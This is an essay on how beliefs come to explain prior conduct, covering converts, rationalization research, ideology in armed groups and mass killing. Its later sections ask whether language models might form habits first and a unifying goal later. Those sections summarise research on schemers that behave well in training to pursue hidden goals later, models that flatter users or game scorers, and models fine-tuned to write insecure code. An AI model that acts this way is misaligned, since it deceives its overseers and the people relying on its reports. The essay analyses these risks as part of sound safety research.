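Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper suggested in 1977 that dissonance explains why beliefs change when people act clearly against their views, and self-perception explains it when they act only a little more strongly than their views would lead them to. Most recruits described in studies of conversion are closer to the second case. They already believed in spirits, disliked abortion or resented the police, and the group asked them to act as if they were surer than they were.

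### Where a whole doctrine comes from

People in these experiments changed how they rated something, but they did not acquire a new worldview. Students who had turned pegs for half an hour rated the task as fairly enjoyable, and students who had argued for higher fees opposed them a little less. Dissonance, self-perception and side bets can make people more favourable to something they have already heard of, or more reluctant to give it up, but it is hard to see how any of them could teach Ruth that present troubles are debts from earlier lives, even if she chanted for years.

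Self-perception is also limited because the calculation gives the probability that Ruth believes in past lives, not the probability that past lives are real. The difference hardly matters for an attitude such as enjoying a task, because someone who decides they enjoyed it has already mostly formed a good opinion of it. To accept a claim about the world, Ruth needs another step. She might tell herself that she is a sensible person and wouldn't spend every Thursday on nonsense.

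Learning from other people is the only one of the four that could give her the whole doctrine, including the names, events and rules that nobody would guess. It could do so without the other three, but they may help explain why she accepts what she learns, while the 37 colleagues who came to supper and drifted away heard much the same things and did not accept them.

A ready-made doctrine also affects how a recruit deals with discomfort. If Ruth feels uneasy about giving strangers leaflets she does not quite believe, she can stop, decide that leaflets do no harm, tell herself she is only doing Ellen a favour, or accept what the leaflets say. The group makes acceptance unusually easy, because its doctrine accounts for the leaflets, the chant and the shared house all at once, and people she likes are ready to explain it. On her own, she would more likely find a separate small reason for each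 activity, such as that chanting is calming and the rent is low. Few people invent a whole system of belief, though experiments on "choice blindness" have found that they readily make up reasons for single acts.

If belief depends on how a group explains what its members do, people who do the same things in different groups should end up with different beliefs. Suppose a church and a socialist party each run a soup kitchen, and a coin toss decides which one each new volunteer joins. After a year, both groups of volunteers may care more about hunger because of the work. But the church's volunteers should be more likely to explain the work as a duty to God, and the party's as a response to capitalism. If the work alone produced these beliefs, both groups would explain it in much the same way.

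Nobody appears to have run an experiment in which people do the same work but hear different reasons for it. Munson's study of activists comes closest, but those who picketed clinics and those who counselled pregnant women did different work and also heard different reasons for it. Hare Krishna cooks learned about karma from the people who taught them to cook, and someone who cooked the same dishes from a recipe book would have had no reason to think about karma.

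## Does a doctrine adopted late guide conduct or only justify it?

Ruth chants and hands out leaflets for months before she can explain why. On one view, a doctrine adopted late only justifies conduct that has other causes, in her case habit and her housemates. On the other, once she adopts the doctrine, it leads her to do things that habit and her housemates would not have led her to do.

While her doctrine, habits and friends all favour the same thing, both views predict that she will do it. They make different predictions only when these conflict:

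| Conflict | If the doctrine only justifies | If the doctrine guides |
|---|---|---|
| The founder's books require a daily chant, but the housemates start to skip it | Ruth skips it too | She sometimes chants alone |
| The books forbid alcohol, which she has always drunk | She goes on drinking and finds an excuse | She tries to stop |
| The books say that people must repay their debts in this life, but nobody in the house takes this to mean money | She decides that the founder was speaking figuratively | She repays money that her brother has forgotten lending her |

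Whether she repays the debt would be the best test, because neither habit nor friendship gives her any reason to do so. Chanting alone might be only habit.

Studies of recruits seldom record conflicts like these, and the few examples support both answers. The student who thought Moon's message was probably true still gave up the group for the sake of his marriage. But the German woman who became dedicated after moving in with Moon's followers later left them to go home as a missionary. Enjoying their company can't have been the only reason for her dedication, though she may have wanted their approval.

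Even a doctrine that only justifies what Ruth already does could affect her conduct. If she felt foolish at the station and would have quit by May without a good reason to continue, her explanation is part of why she is still there in June. So the first view, taken strictly, is true only if she would have kept going without an explanation.

In a 2016 work quoted in *Irrational Rationales*, Fredholm argued that many jihadists knew or cared little about religion and decided to fight before they took any interest in a religious justification, so their ideology was "used rather than followed". But that order of events doesn't show that they never came to follow it. A man who joins for the fighting and later comes to believe that martyrs go to paradise may volunteer for a mission he would once have refused. To show that such men only used their ideology, a researcher would need to know what they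 did when it forbade something they wanted.

### How an invented reason could become a real one

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, offers a detailed argument for the second view. Psychologists usually treat rationalization as a mistake, since a reason that someone invents after acting can't have caused the act. Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, agrees that the reason is a fiction but thinks it can be a useful one. His account has four steps:

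1. A person acts from instinct, habit or a social norm, without working out the consequences.
2. She infers the beliefs and desires that would have made the act reasonable, as if she had reasoned her way to it.
3. She adopts those beliefs and desires, although they played no part in the act.
4. She uses them in later reasoning, including about situations that the instinct, habit or norm does not cover.

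In Fiji, for example, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women from eating certain kinds of seafood. Most of these are toxic and especially dangerous to babies, but the women don't know this precisely and mostly avoid them because everyone does. A mother who asks herself why she avoids a fish may conclude that it is dangerous. That wasn't her motive, but it is true, and she can now decide not to feed the fish to her baby or a sick relative, even though the taboo doesn't forbid it.

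Cushman's account differs from self-perception theory in treating conduct as evidence about the world as well as about the person's own beliefs. Conduct is good evidence about the world only if something in the world has shaped it. Cushman thinks this is usually so, because evolution shapes instincts, rewards shape habits, and societies tend to keep customs that work.

He describes the second step as an approximation of Bayes' rule:

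P(desires, beliefs | act) ∝ P(act | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

A set of desires and beliefs explains an act well if it was plausible to begin with and would have made the act likely. Someone who recoils from a snake therefore concludes that snakes bite, not that they shoot crossbows. Either belief would make recoiling likely, but only the first is plausible.

The formula also shows how much a group can influence the result. Suppose the Fijian mother considers two explanations, that the fish is poisonous and that eating it offends a spirit. Both would make avoiding it equally reasonable, so her avoiding it can't help her choose between them. If she thought poison three times as likely as a spirit beforehand, she still will. Her choice could matter later, though. If she fears poison, she will keep the fish from her sick uncle, but if she fears the spirit, she may let him eat it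 after a prayer. In Ruth's house, the other members treat one explanation as obvious, so she is likely to choose theirs. The explanation she adopts for her chanting might then influence what else she does, which the chanting alone doesn't determine.

Habits can supply new aims as well as new beliefs. A tennis player who always runs to the net after serving may decide that she is trying to attack while her opponent is off balance. If she adopts this as an aim, she can plan other ways to pursue it when her usual routine isn't working.

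Cushman points out that people who choose between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, later rate the one they chose more highly and are more likely to choose it again. This suggests that a preference formed after a choice can affect later choices. But choosing the toaster again is not new conduct, and habit could also explain the repeated choice.

### Objections to Cushman

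The title of Stafford's commentary, *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, suggests the most basic criticism, which is that people rationalize much less than psychologists suppose. Cushman concedes that the effects in standard experiments are usually small. In one, experimenters tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen one holiday destination over another, and their preferences moved by only 0.06 points on a 6-point scale. He replies that people had little to learn from such a choice, because the experimenters had made it at random. Somebody who feels strongly drawn to Greece in a travel agency has more reason to ask what the feeling means.

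That reasonably explains the small effects, but it also means the best-controlled experiments provide little support for his theory. Cushman accepts that researchers still have to find out how often and how strongly the useful kind of rationalization affects people's thinking.

Other critics note that people's attitudes predict their later behaviour much better than their behaviour predicts their later attitudes. Cushman answers that his theory needs attitudes to guide behaviour, since improving beliefs would be pointless if they had no effect. He compares rationalization to sleep, which takes up less of the day than waking but makes the waking hours more productive. His reply shows that the finding is compatible with his theory, but not that many of the attitudes that guide people began as rationalizations.

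*Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that Cushman goes too far in claiming that rationalization is mostly right on average, since it may work well in some areas of life and badly in many important ones. Cushman defends inherited customs by comparing them to a recipe. A child who ignored how others bake bread and worked it out alone would probably make a worse loaf than an obedient apprentice. But he grants that customs can be out of date or morally abhorrent.

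His defence is much weaker for a new sect than for an old society. Bo and Peep's rules were at most a few years old, so their followers had no long record of which rules worked. A practice can also survive because it helps the group, even if it reflects nothing true. Leafleting brings in recruits whether or not past lives are real, so Ruth can't learn anything about past lives from her group's leafleting. Still, a false doctrine can guide conduct just as well as a true one, so this objection doesn't support the view that late doctrines are only stories.

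Several philosophers and psychologists supported that view more directly by doubting whether people use beliefs and desires to make plans. Talk of reasons might just be a convenient way to describe and predict behaviour, as when someone says that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer. If so, Ruth's doctrine would only be a way of describing what she does. Cushman replies that many experiments show that people, unlike thermostats, build models of what their actions will lead to and use them to choose. He is right that people sometimes reason, but this doesn't show that they reason from beliefs they acquired by rationalizing.

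Cushman also accepted that people often rationalize before they act, and sometimes won't act without a rationalization. For example, a man who usually has cake knows that he has eaten enough and should just have tea. Then it occurs to him that it's Lisa's birthday and she would be disappointed if he refused the cake. His wish for cake came first, but without an excuse he might have had only tea. A justification can therefore affect whether somebody acts, even when the motive came from elsewhere.

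### Defending an answer one never gave

In experiments on choice blindness, researchers get people to justify a choice they didn't make. In the first experiment, in 2005, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes presented the other face as the one they had picked. Many didn't notice the switch and readily explained why they preferred that face.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tried this with political opinions, in two Swedish experiments with 140 and 232 people:

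1. Each participant used a tablet to rate 12 political statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). One statement proposed that the state should take elementary schools back from local authorities.
2. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with the participant. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale.
3. Half the participants only had to say what each answer was. The other half also had to give their reasons for it.
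4. Everyone rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

Participants could change any answer that looked wrong. They corrected about half of the answers that the tablet had moved and accepted the rest as their own. The table gives combined estimates from both experiments of how far their later ratings had shifted towards the false answer.

| What the participant did with the false answer | Shift after a few minutes | Shift after a week |
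|---|---|---|
| Corrected it | 3 to 4 points | About 2 points |
| Accepted it without giving reasons | About 20 points | About 10 points |
| Accepted it and gave reasons | About 30 points | About 20 points |

When participants had accepted a false answer to a statement, their rating a week later was still on the opposite side from their original one in 41 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second. For answers the tablet hadn't moved, the figures were 12 and 17 per cent.

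These results exaggerate the effect, because participants were more likely to accept a false answer on a question they felt unsure about. Comparing all the moved answers with all the unmoved ones is fairer, since the tablet chose at random which to move. By that measure, false answers shifted opinions by 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and by roughly 5 to 7 points after a week.

The evidence that giving reasons increased the shift is also weaker than the table suggests. Participants who had to give reasons corrected somewhat more of the false answers (53 against 44 per cent in the first experiment, and 56 against 46 per cent in the second), so the ones they still accepted may have been on questions where their opinions were weakest. If the corrected answers are included, giving reasons added only about 3 points to the shift in each experiment, which could be chance. Participants who spent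 longer defending a false answer they had accepted did not shift significantly further.

Even so, the experiments are evidence that reasons people give after the fact can have an effect. The false answers came from a computer program, not from participants' habits or friends, and part of the shift lasted a week without anyone reinforcing it. But Strandberg and colleagues suggest that participants may have combined a memory of their real answer with a memory of the false one. Some may have been repeating what they thought they had said before, without changing their minds about schools.

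Participants also didn't have to act on their new opinion. Strandberg, in *The malleability of political attitudes*, describes choice-blindness studies run close to real elections that also examined voting intentions. An intention to vote is closer to conduct than a mark on a scale, but it takes almost no effort. A better test would ask people who had defended a false answer in favour of free homework help to give up an evening to provide it.

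### Ideology as a tool and as a commitment

Members of armed groups do suffer consequences for what they do, and researchers disagree about how much ideology influences their conduct. Gutiérrez Sanín and Wood (2014), in *Ideology in civil war*, argue that circumstances and incentives alone cannot explain why armed groups behave so differently from one another. They think ideology is an instrument that helps leaders turn recruits with mixed motives into a disciplined force, and that it can also be a commitment that limits what a group is willing to do.

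As with Ruth, commitment and strategy are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. Imagine two rebel groups that could both raise money by kidnapping villagers. One teaches that it is fighting for the villagers, and it refuses. If kidnapping would have helped the group overall, the refusal looks like commitment. But villagers whom the rebels leave alone may hide them from government troops, so restraint could also be good strategy. A researcher would need to find a group that kept to its ideology when doing so clearly harmed it.

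Ideology can't be purely a tool for everyone, because a slogan would do little to hold an army together if no recruit believed it or thought others did. Some people must accept it, or at least fear those who do.

### Killing with few true believers

Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, examines this question in large-scale violence against civilians, including Stalin's repression and the Rwandan genocide. Sceptics about ideology conclude that it was mostly a pretext, because few of the killers seem to have been deeply committed to any doctrine. Leader Maynard accepts that observation but rejects the conclusion, because he thinks the sceptics and many of their opponents wrongly assume that ideology works only through true believers.

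In his account, most killers fall somewhere between devotion and indifference. Many have only recently accepted the justifications for killing, and accept them half-heartedly or as something everyone takes for granted. Others don't accept them, but go along because of pressure from their superiors and comrades, or to advance their careers. Social pressure may make such a man act, but his organization's ideology determines what he is pressured to do, and in another organization he might have felt just as much pressure to protect the people he killed.

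Some invented figures show how easily a researcher could miss this. A militia commander believes that village teachers are enemy spies and orders his 100 men to burn down the schools:

| What the men believe about teachers | Number of men | Number who take part |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced that they are spies | 10 | 10 |
| Half believe it | 60 | 55 |
| Do not believe it | 30 | 20 |

Two-thirds of the unbelievers take part. If all 100 men had been unbelievers and had taken part at the same rate, about 67 would have done so instead of 85, so the men's own beliefs account for about 18 of the 85. They may account for more, since part of the pressure on the unbelievers comes from comrades who do believe. But without the commander's belief there would have been no order, and none of the 85 would have burned a school. A researcher who compared the men only with one another would conclude that ideology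 made a modest difference. To measure the effect of the commander's ideology, the researcher would have to compare this militia with one whose commander had no such belief.

Leader Maynard makes a comparison of that kind for the genocide of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire between 1915 and 1917. Ottoman leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia in the First World War. Most Armenians did not, the leaders had less extreme ways to guard against a revolt, and other European empires with similar fears about their minorities did not try to annihilate them. He concludes that war and fear were not enough to explain the genocide, which made sense to the leaders only because of what they believed about Armenians and Ottoman security. The empires differed in many other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ideology, but it shows that the strategic danger alone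 did not make genocide inevitable.

Mass killing can also harm those who order it. In Guatemala, the army's massacres of Maya communities drove many Maya to join the guerrillas the army was fighting. Simple self-interest does not explain the massacres well. The officers may just have miscalculated, but Leader Maynard argues that ideology affects such calculations by shaping whom leaders see as a threat and what they expect violence to achieve. In his view, the beliefs that matter most are extreme versions of ordinary ideas about security, rather than dreams of a perfect society. Leaders may believe, for example, that certain civilians are dangerous, that they are guilty of crimes and that there is no alternative to killing them.

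He also answers the claim that such beliefs rationalize self-interest or old hatreds. Many people in Myanmar who supported violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, had little at stake in the region where the Rohingya lived and hardly knew any of them. One local official had never met a Muslim and thanked Facebook for giving him "true information", and one woman said her fear of Muslims began with the news. These people probably learned their beliefs from others and were not covering up a private motive. But they supported the violence and did not necessarily take part in it, so their statements are weak evidence of whether someone who had already killed would invent reasons afterwards.

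Leader Maynard finds that the main justifications for mass killing usually exist before it begins. This is compatible with Williams's claim that many individual killers adopt the ideology only after taking part, because an organization can hold a doctrine long before a recruit accepts it. Likewise, Ruth's group had leaflets before she believed in past lives, because its founder already believed in them. Her own belief may only reconcile her to the work, even though the work exists because of the founder's belief.

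A doctrine may also affect a person's conduct more as he gains authority. A recruit who joined a militia for companionship and later accepted its ideology may at first do only what he would have done anyway. If he becomes a commander, he has to decide which villages to attack and whom to spare, and his old habits and friendships may not settle those questions. Researchers could test this by comparing commanders who adopted the ideology after joining with commanders who believed it from the start. If a doctrine adopted late only justifies conduct, the two groups should give different orders whenever the ideology conflicts with what is convenient or popular with their men.

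## Could an AI model form habits first and a goal that explains them later?

A militia commander who adopts an ideology late may still use it to settle cases that his old habits don't cover. Some AI safety researchers think a language model could develop in a similar order. Training would first give it many separate habits. Later, it would form a single goal that explains those habits and determines what it does in unfamiliar situations. These researchers argue mainly from how training works, and when they compare models with people, they compare them with moral philosophers more often than with converts.

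A language model is a program that produces text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe two main stages of training. In *pre-training*, the model predicts how passages from books, news articles, computer code and online conversations continue. After each batch, a procedure called *gradient descent* changes the weights slightly to improve the predictions. In *post-training*, the model responds to requests, people or automatic checks grade the responses, and gradient descent makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the grade a *reward*, but it only determines how the weights change.

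Post-training leaves a model with *habits*, behaviours that have become likely in certain situations. A model that apologizes whenever a user complains has a habit, whether or not it has an aim in apologizing. A model has the *goal* of keeping users happy if it represents their happiness in some way and chooses actions because they will bring it about. Such a model would stop apologizing to a user who finds apologies annoying, while a model with only the habit would continue. A *unifying goal* is one explicit aim from which many separate habits could be derived.

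A model's reports about its goals may have little to do with its habits or its actual goals. Researchers once began the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with words about a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a common goal of dangerous AIs in stories. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's post-training encouraged that goal.

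### Habits before a goal

The argument that habits come first and a goal later has four premises:

1. Training gives a model many habits tied to particular situations before it gives the model any general goal.
2. Something then favours bringing these habits under one goal.
3. That goal fits the habits, whatever the designers intended.
4. Once it has formed, the goal decides what the model does in new situations.

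Moderate doubts about each of the four premises add up. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only about 24 per cent.

The first premise resembles *shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, in this case around friends.

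Post-training could build a model's habits in much the same way, because it rewards particular responses to particular requests. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) cites a game-playing program whose trainers wanted it to collect a gold coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the program learned to go right. Going right was enough to earn the reward, so its training didn't require a goal about coins.

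But a general goal could also form early and produce the habits. A pre-trained model has already learned from text what helping someone involves, and post-training might connect its behaviour to that concept almost at once. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how likely training is to produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. His best guess is that a schemer would most likely arise if training produces a suitable goal by chance early on and then fails to replace it.

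If an AI model forms one goal first and that goal produces its behaviour, the model should improve in several areas at about the same time, including some that nobody has rewarded yet. If habits come first, it should improve mainly in the rewarded areas, though a habit can also spread to similar situations.

A model may well both follow habits and reason from a goal. Carlsmith argues that a wide range of tasks favours reasoning from a goal, while a narrow range favours quick rules. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, even though the same rules would fail in another market.

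### Why habits might merge into a goal

In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) makes the fullest case for the second premise. He uses *systematization* to mean the process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as other people and ends up caring mainly about maximizing welfare.

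In his account, pressure towards simplicity favours replacing many values with one, while "conservatism" favours keeping existing ones. Neural networks, including language models, have a known bias towards simple solutions, which developers often strengthen. But gradient descent changes the weights only a little at a time, which tends to preserve what the network has already learned.

Whether a goal is simpler than the habits it explains can depend on whether the model is already able to work out what the goal requires. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has 20 habits, each of which takes up one unit of its capacity. A goal that takes up 6 units would reproduce 17 of them and leave 3 as exceptions, so the total would fall from 20 units to 9. But the model also has to be able to work out what the goal requires. If it already has that ability for other reasons, the total stays at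 9. If training has to build the ability and this takes up another 15 units, the total comes to 24, and keeping the separate habits is simpler. Ngo acknowledges this problem and leaves it open.

The three exceptions took up 15 per cent of the space before the merger and a third afterwards, so further pressure towards simplicity would fall heavily on them. Ngo expects leftover values to be vulnerable in this way. If one of the three is the habit of admitting mistakes, the model could lose it.

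One reader of Ngo's essay objected that a mind with three values has no reason to adopt a fourth from which the three could be derived. At most, the reader argued, it would use the fourth as a shortcut and keep checking it against the others. Ngo replied that separate values often give no clear answer when they conflict, and that a capable mind would probably find and repair such gaps. Another reader pointed out that people can also settle a conflict by adding an exception, as chess players do when they refine their rules with experience. A model could keep adding exceptions throughout training and never form a general principle.

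Ngo expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people, because brains have less capacity and less data than large networks and so need to simplify more. He agrees that his theory is very speculative.

Reflection might lead a model from habits to a goal, even if simplicity does not. In an example of Carlsmith's, a model that has learned to collect gold coins starts with a tangle of coin-related impulses, which serve it well enough for much of its training. It then examines its aims and decides that what it "really wants" is as many coins as possible for all time. Carlsmith compares this with people who take up very long-term aims after studying ethics, but he doubts that we should expect it. Many people never systematize their aims and still do difficult work, and those who do reflect often choose short-term aims.

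The urge to systematize may not be natural to people. A reply to Ngo, *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, suggests that modern Westerners learned to systematize from scientific thinking and later applied the habit to their values. If so, a language model could have learned the same habit from their writing.

Developers might also encourage it by accident. Ngo imagines developers rewarding models for accurately describing their intentions before starting a task. Intentions that are quick to describe and justify would then have an advantage over a long list of habits and exceptions.

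### Three goals that fit the same habits

Suppose post-training has rewarded a model for writing code that passes tests, giving answers that please users, and finishing the tasks it starts. A bookkeeper called Priya later asks the model to check a payroll program before she pays her staff. The program passes its tests, but the model finds that the program underpays part-time workers. Priya has said she hopes to hear that everything is fine so she can go home. According to the instructions, an automatic scorer will count the faults the model reports.

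| Possible goal | Why it fits the three habits | What it recommends in Priya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Help people | Working code, good answers and finished tasks are useful | Report the underpayment, although Priya will have to stay late |
| Win approval | People like working code, pleasing answers and finished tasks | Tell Priya that the program is ready |
| Score highly | All three earned high grades | Report the underpayment along with 30 harmless oddities |

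All three goals would have produced the same behaviour in training, so a developer who watched all of it could not tell which one the model had, or whether it had any of them. The goal that forms would depend on something other than the rewards, such as which goal is simplest for the model to represent. In an example Hubinger gives, researchers train models to sort blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, then swap the colours. Sorting by colour or by shape would have worked equally well in training, but the models consistently sort by colour.

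The goals in the table are also less definite than they look. Telling Priya that the program is ready wins her approval tonight, but only until her staff complain. "Score highly" has no clear meaning where nothing is being scored, so Ngo expects a model with that goal to move towards a goal that applies in more situations.

Contrary to the third premise, a goal that fits the model's habits can also fit the designers' intention. If Priya's model has the goal of helping people, its designers have what they wanted. Ngo's own list of possible unifying goals includes benevolence as well as power over the world. Whether the goal fits both depends largely on which habits the graders have rewarded. If they sometimes gave high marks to answers that only seemed trustworthy, the goal of winning approval would explain the model's record better than the goal of helping people.

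A model's goal might also come from one habit that prevails over the others, rather than from a summary of them all. In a later discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a critic of shard theory expects a more goal-directed shard, or a set of them, to eventually dominate the model's behavior. The resulting goal would reflect one part of the model's training and might explain its other habits poorly.

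A capable model may also come to understand what its designers want. Hubinger describes three ways in which a model that starts with rough habits could end up performing perfectly in training:

1. Training corrects the habits until they match the designers' intention.
2. Training replaces them with the aim of finding out what the designers want and doing it.
3. Training turns them into long-term goals, and the model, which by now understands how training works, behaves well so that it can pursue those goals later.

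He illustrates these with Buck Shlegeris's analogy of three people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants what God wants, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell. The early habits survive as the final goal only in Pascal's case, and even then several rough aims could each become a separate long-term goal.

Hubinger thinks training would take the third route most easily, because extending an existing aim into the future is a small change. Carlsmith is less sure, because gradient descent works in tiny steps, and each step normally has to improve the reward. He doubts that any tiny change to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him plan for the distant future, but he can't rule out that training could do something similar to a model.

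### Would the goal take over?

Researchers often picture a model as having a slot that holds a goal and an engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. In such a model, a new goal would govern new situations as soon as it formed. Carlsmith doubts that people work this way. For example, someone who hadn't wanted a cookie might take one while walking past the jar, without deciding to.

He also imagines Bob, an animal-rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. Bob's goal requires him to work efficiently, but he would probably handle the animals gently and be distracted by horror. A model could similarly keep its old habits. Even if Priya's model has formed the goal of winning approval, a strong habit of reporting errors might lead it to mention the underpayment.

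A model might also form a goal only when it encounters something unlike its training. Ngo compares this with a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. Developers who tested such a model beforehand would correctly find habits and no unifying goal.

A goal also might not last. Hubinger's Pascal keeps his own aims while he obeys the Bible, and Hubinger expects a model's goals to become fixed once they no longer affect its performance. But the real Pascal expected practice to change a person's beliefs. Carlsmith similarly raises the possibility that gradient descent, which keeps adjusting a model that is only pretending, may change its goals as well as its behaviour.

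### Does the order affect the result?

Even if habits come first, they may have no influence on the goal that follows. Ruth's diary would show that she chanted before she believed, even if a book she read alone had convinced her. Similarly, the records of a training run could show habits before a goal, even if training would have produced the same goal whatever habits came first.

Hubinger calls training *path dependent* if similar runs can produce very different models because of what happened along the way. If path dependence is low, training always arrives at much the same simple solution, and early habits are only a stage on the way there. He found evidence for both possibilities. Copies of one language model given the same further training sometimes performed very differently on new tasks. But some networks learning arithmetic make no progress for a long time and then learn exactly the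 right method, whatever they were doing before. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

Carlsmith objects that "path dependence" combines several questions. Differences between copies suggest that their random starting weights matter, but they don't suggest that having to build a model step by step matters. Work by Chris Mingard and others suggests that sometimes it doesn't, because training gave roughly the results one would expect from drawing weights at random until a set performed well. The steps probably do matter in evolution. Animals have not evolved wheels, perhaps because no series of small, useful steps leads to one. Carlsmith guesses that the path matters in training too.

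If the view Hubinger leans toward is right, the first premise could be true and make no difference to the model's final goal. That goal would depend on everything the model was trained on, so a developer could not change it by teaching the same habits in another order.

### A character instead of a new goal

Marks and colleagues have a different explanation for why a model's habits fit together. To predict how a story or an online argument continues, a model has to represent what the people in it believe and want. By the end of pre-training, it can therefore imitate many characters. Post-training selects one of these, "the Assistant", and refines it. When developers reward an answer, the model becomes more like the sort of character who would give it.

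On this view, training has brought out a character in Priya's model, something like a conscientious colleague, a flatterer or a student who cares only about marks. The model had learned each character's aims and further habits from text before post-training began. The three rewarded habits determined which of those aims it took on, and it didn't have to work out a goal from them. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the idea, describes human-like behaviour as the default, not something developers have to instil.

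The effect of a habit also depends on its context. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying, who learns to be a bully, with a child praised for playing a bully in the school play, who learns to act. Self-perception theory similarly predicts that adults are less likely to infer a belief from their own behavior when they have an obvious outside reason for it.

If this explanation is right, the pressure towards simplicity that Ngo expects to merge habits into a new goal would usually favour a character the model can already imitate. Reusing such a character is probably easier for gradient descent than building a new goal from scratch, just as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs.

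Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their explanation is. Training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to imitate, as it did when programs learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone. Much more post-training might make this more likely, but Marks and colleagues did not find their explanation any less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

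They also describe a mixed case, in which a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to another character whenever a user loses interest. None of the characters would be trying to keep the user engaged, but the switching would have that effect. The goal of keeping users engaged could then explain the model's behaviour as a whole without belonging to any character it plays.

### How a model differs from a recruit

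Recruits who practise before they are convinced usually lean towards the group's outlook already. Ruth, for example, was open to the idea of past lives, which made her more likely to accept her group's teaching. Pre-training exposes a model to far more doctrines than any recruit has read, along with the arguments against them, and the model can write a sermon for or against most of them. This familiarity is different from leaning towards one doctrine, and it leaves many teachings available to the model.

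Recruits also rarely have to work out a doctrine that unifies their habits, because other members teach them one. A model has no group members to do this, and the studies of recruits offer little evidence that a person left alone with a set of habits would develop such a doctrine.

However, developers can supply a doctrine in writing. Marks and colleagues regard the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character for post-training to draw out. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* (2026) describes "character training", which is meant to give a model stable traits and values across conversations, and reports that there was little public research on the subject as of mid-2026. A model that learns its habits and the reasons for them together is more like a child brought up in a religion than like Ruth.

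Developers also impose a model's behaviour. Most of the workshop guests whom Barker tracked never joined the Unification Church, so its way of life presumably suited those who did. A model can't leave training as those guests could leave the workshops, and its developers can continue training it until its behaviour changes, whatever it was inclined to do before.

A model that understood how developers had trained it would have little reason to infer a goal from its habits, just as Ruth could infer little from attending under pressure. But gradient descent changes the weights directly, so it could build a goal into a model that had never examined its own behaviour.

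Developers can also use this control over training to run something like the soup-kitchen experiment on models. They can train two copies of a model to do the same work, give each copy a different written explanation for it, and compare how the copies act when the explanations imply different actions.

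## What do experiments on language models show about habits and later explanations?

Researchers can give a language model a habit, then test how the model describes it and what else the model does. Suppose they train a model to recommend the riskier of two bets. If the model answers "risk" when asked what it prefers, it has described its habit. If it also starts recommending dangerous driving and untested medicines, its character has changed. If it advises a user to take a safe, well-paid job so the user will have more money to bet, it is acting on a goal, because the advice contradicts its habit and makes sense only as a way to get more bets placed. Several experiments have produced models that describe their habits or change character, but evidence of a goal that explains the habits and governs new actions is much harder to find.

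### Can a model describe its own habits?

Models can often describe habits that nobody has described to them. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in January 2025. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used three of the same set-ups to see how little training it takes. They *fine-tuned* each model, meaning they trained a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples, none of which described the habit. They then asked each model questions about itself and counted the answers that matched what it had learned to do.

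| Trained habit | Model | A question asked afterwards | Answers that matched the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a risky bet over a safe one | Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing code with security flaws | Qwen 2.5 Coder (32 billion) | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" without saying it first | Gemma 2 (27 billion) | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% |
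| The same game with "spring" | Gemma 2 (27 billion) | The same | 56% |

The training changed very little of each model. A layer of a model multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a large table of weights *W*. Bozoukov and colleagues kept *W* fixed and trained a small addition to it in a single layer, which then computed (*W* + α*BA*)*x*. *B* is one column of numbers, *A* is one row, and α is a fixed number that scales the addition. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, this means adjusting 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Training every layer much more extensively worked only slightly better in the word game and no better in the other two tasks.

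They could even replace the addition with a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity for every question. The best of these vectors produced matching answers 100, 87, 66 and 61 per cent of the time.

That result suggests a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. If the vector pushes the model towards the idea of risk in general, the model will pick risky bets and will also answer "risk" when asked what it likes. Its answer is accurate, but it hasn't inferred this from its earlier choices, as people do in Bem's self-perception theory. The questions contained no record of those choices.

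Other evidence suggests that models have some access to their own tendencies that Bem's outside observer lacks. In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models predicted it better than other models trained on the same data did, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

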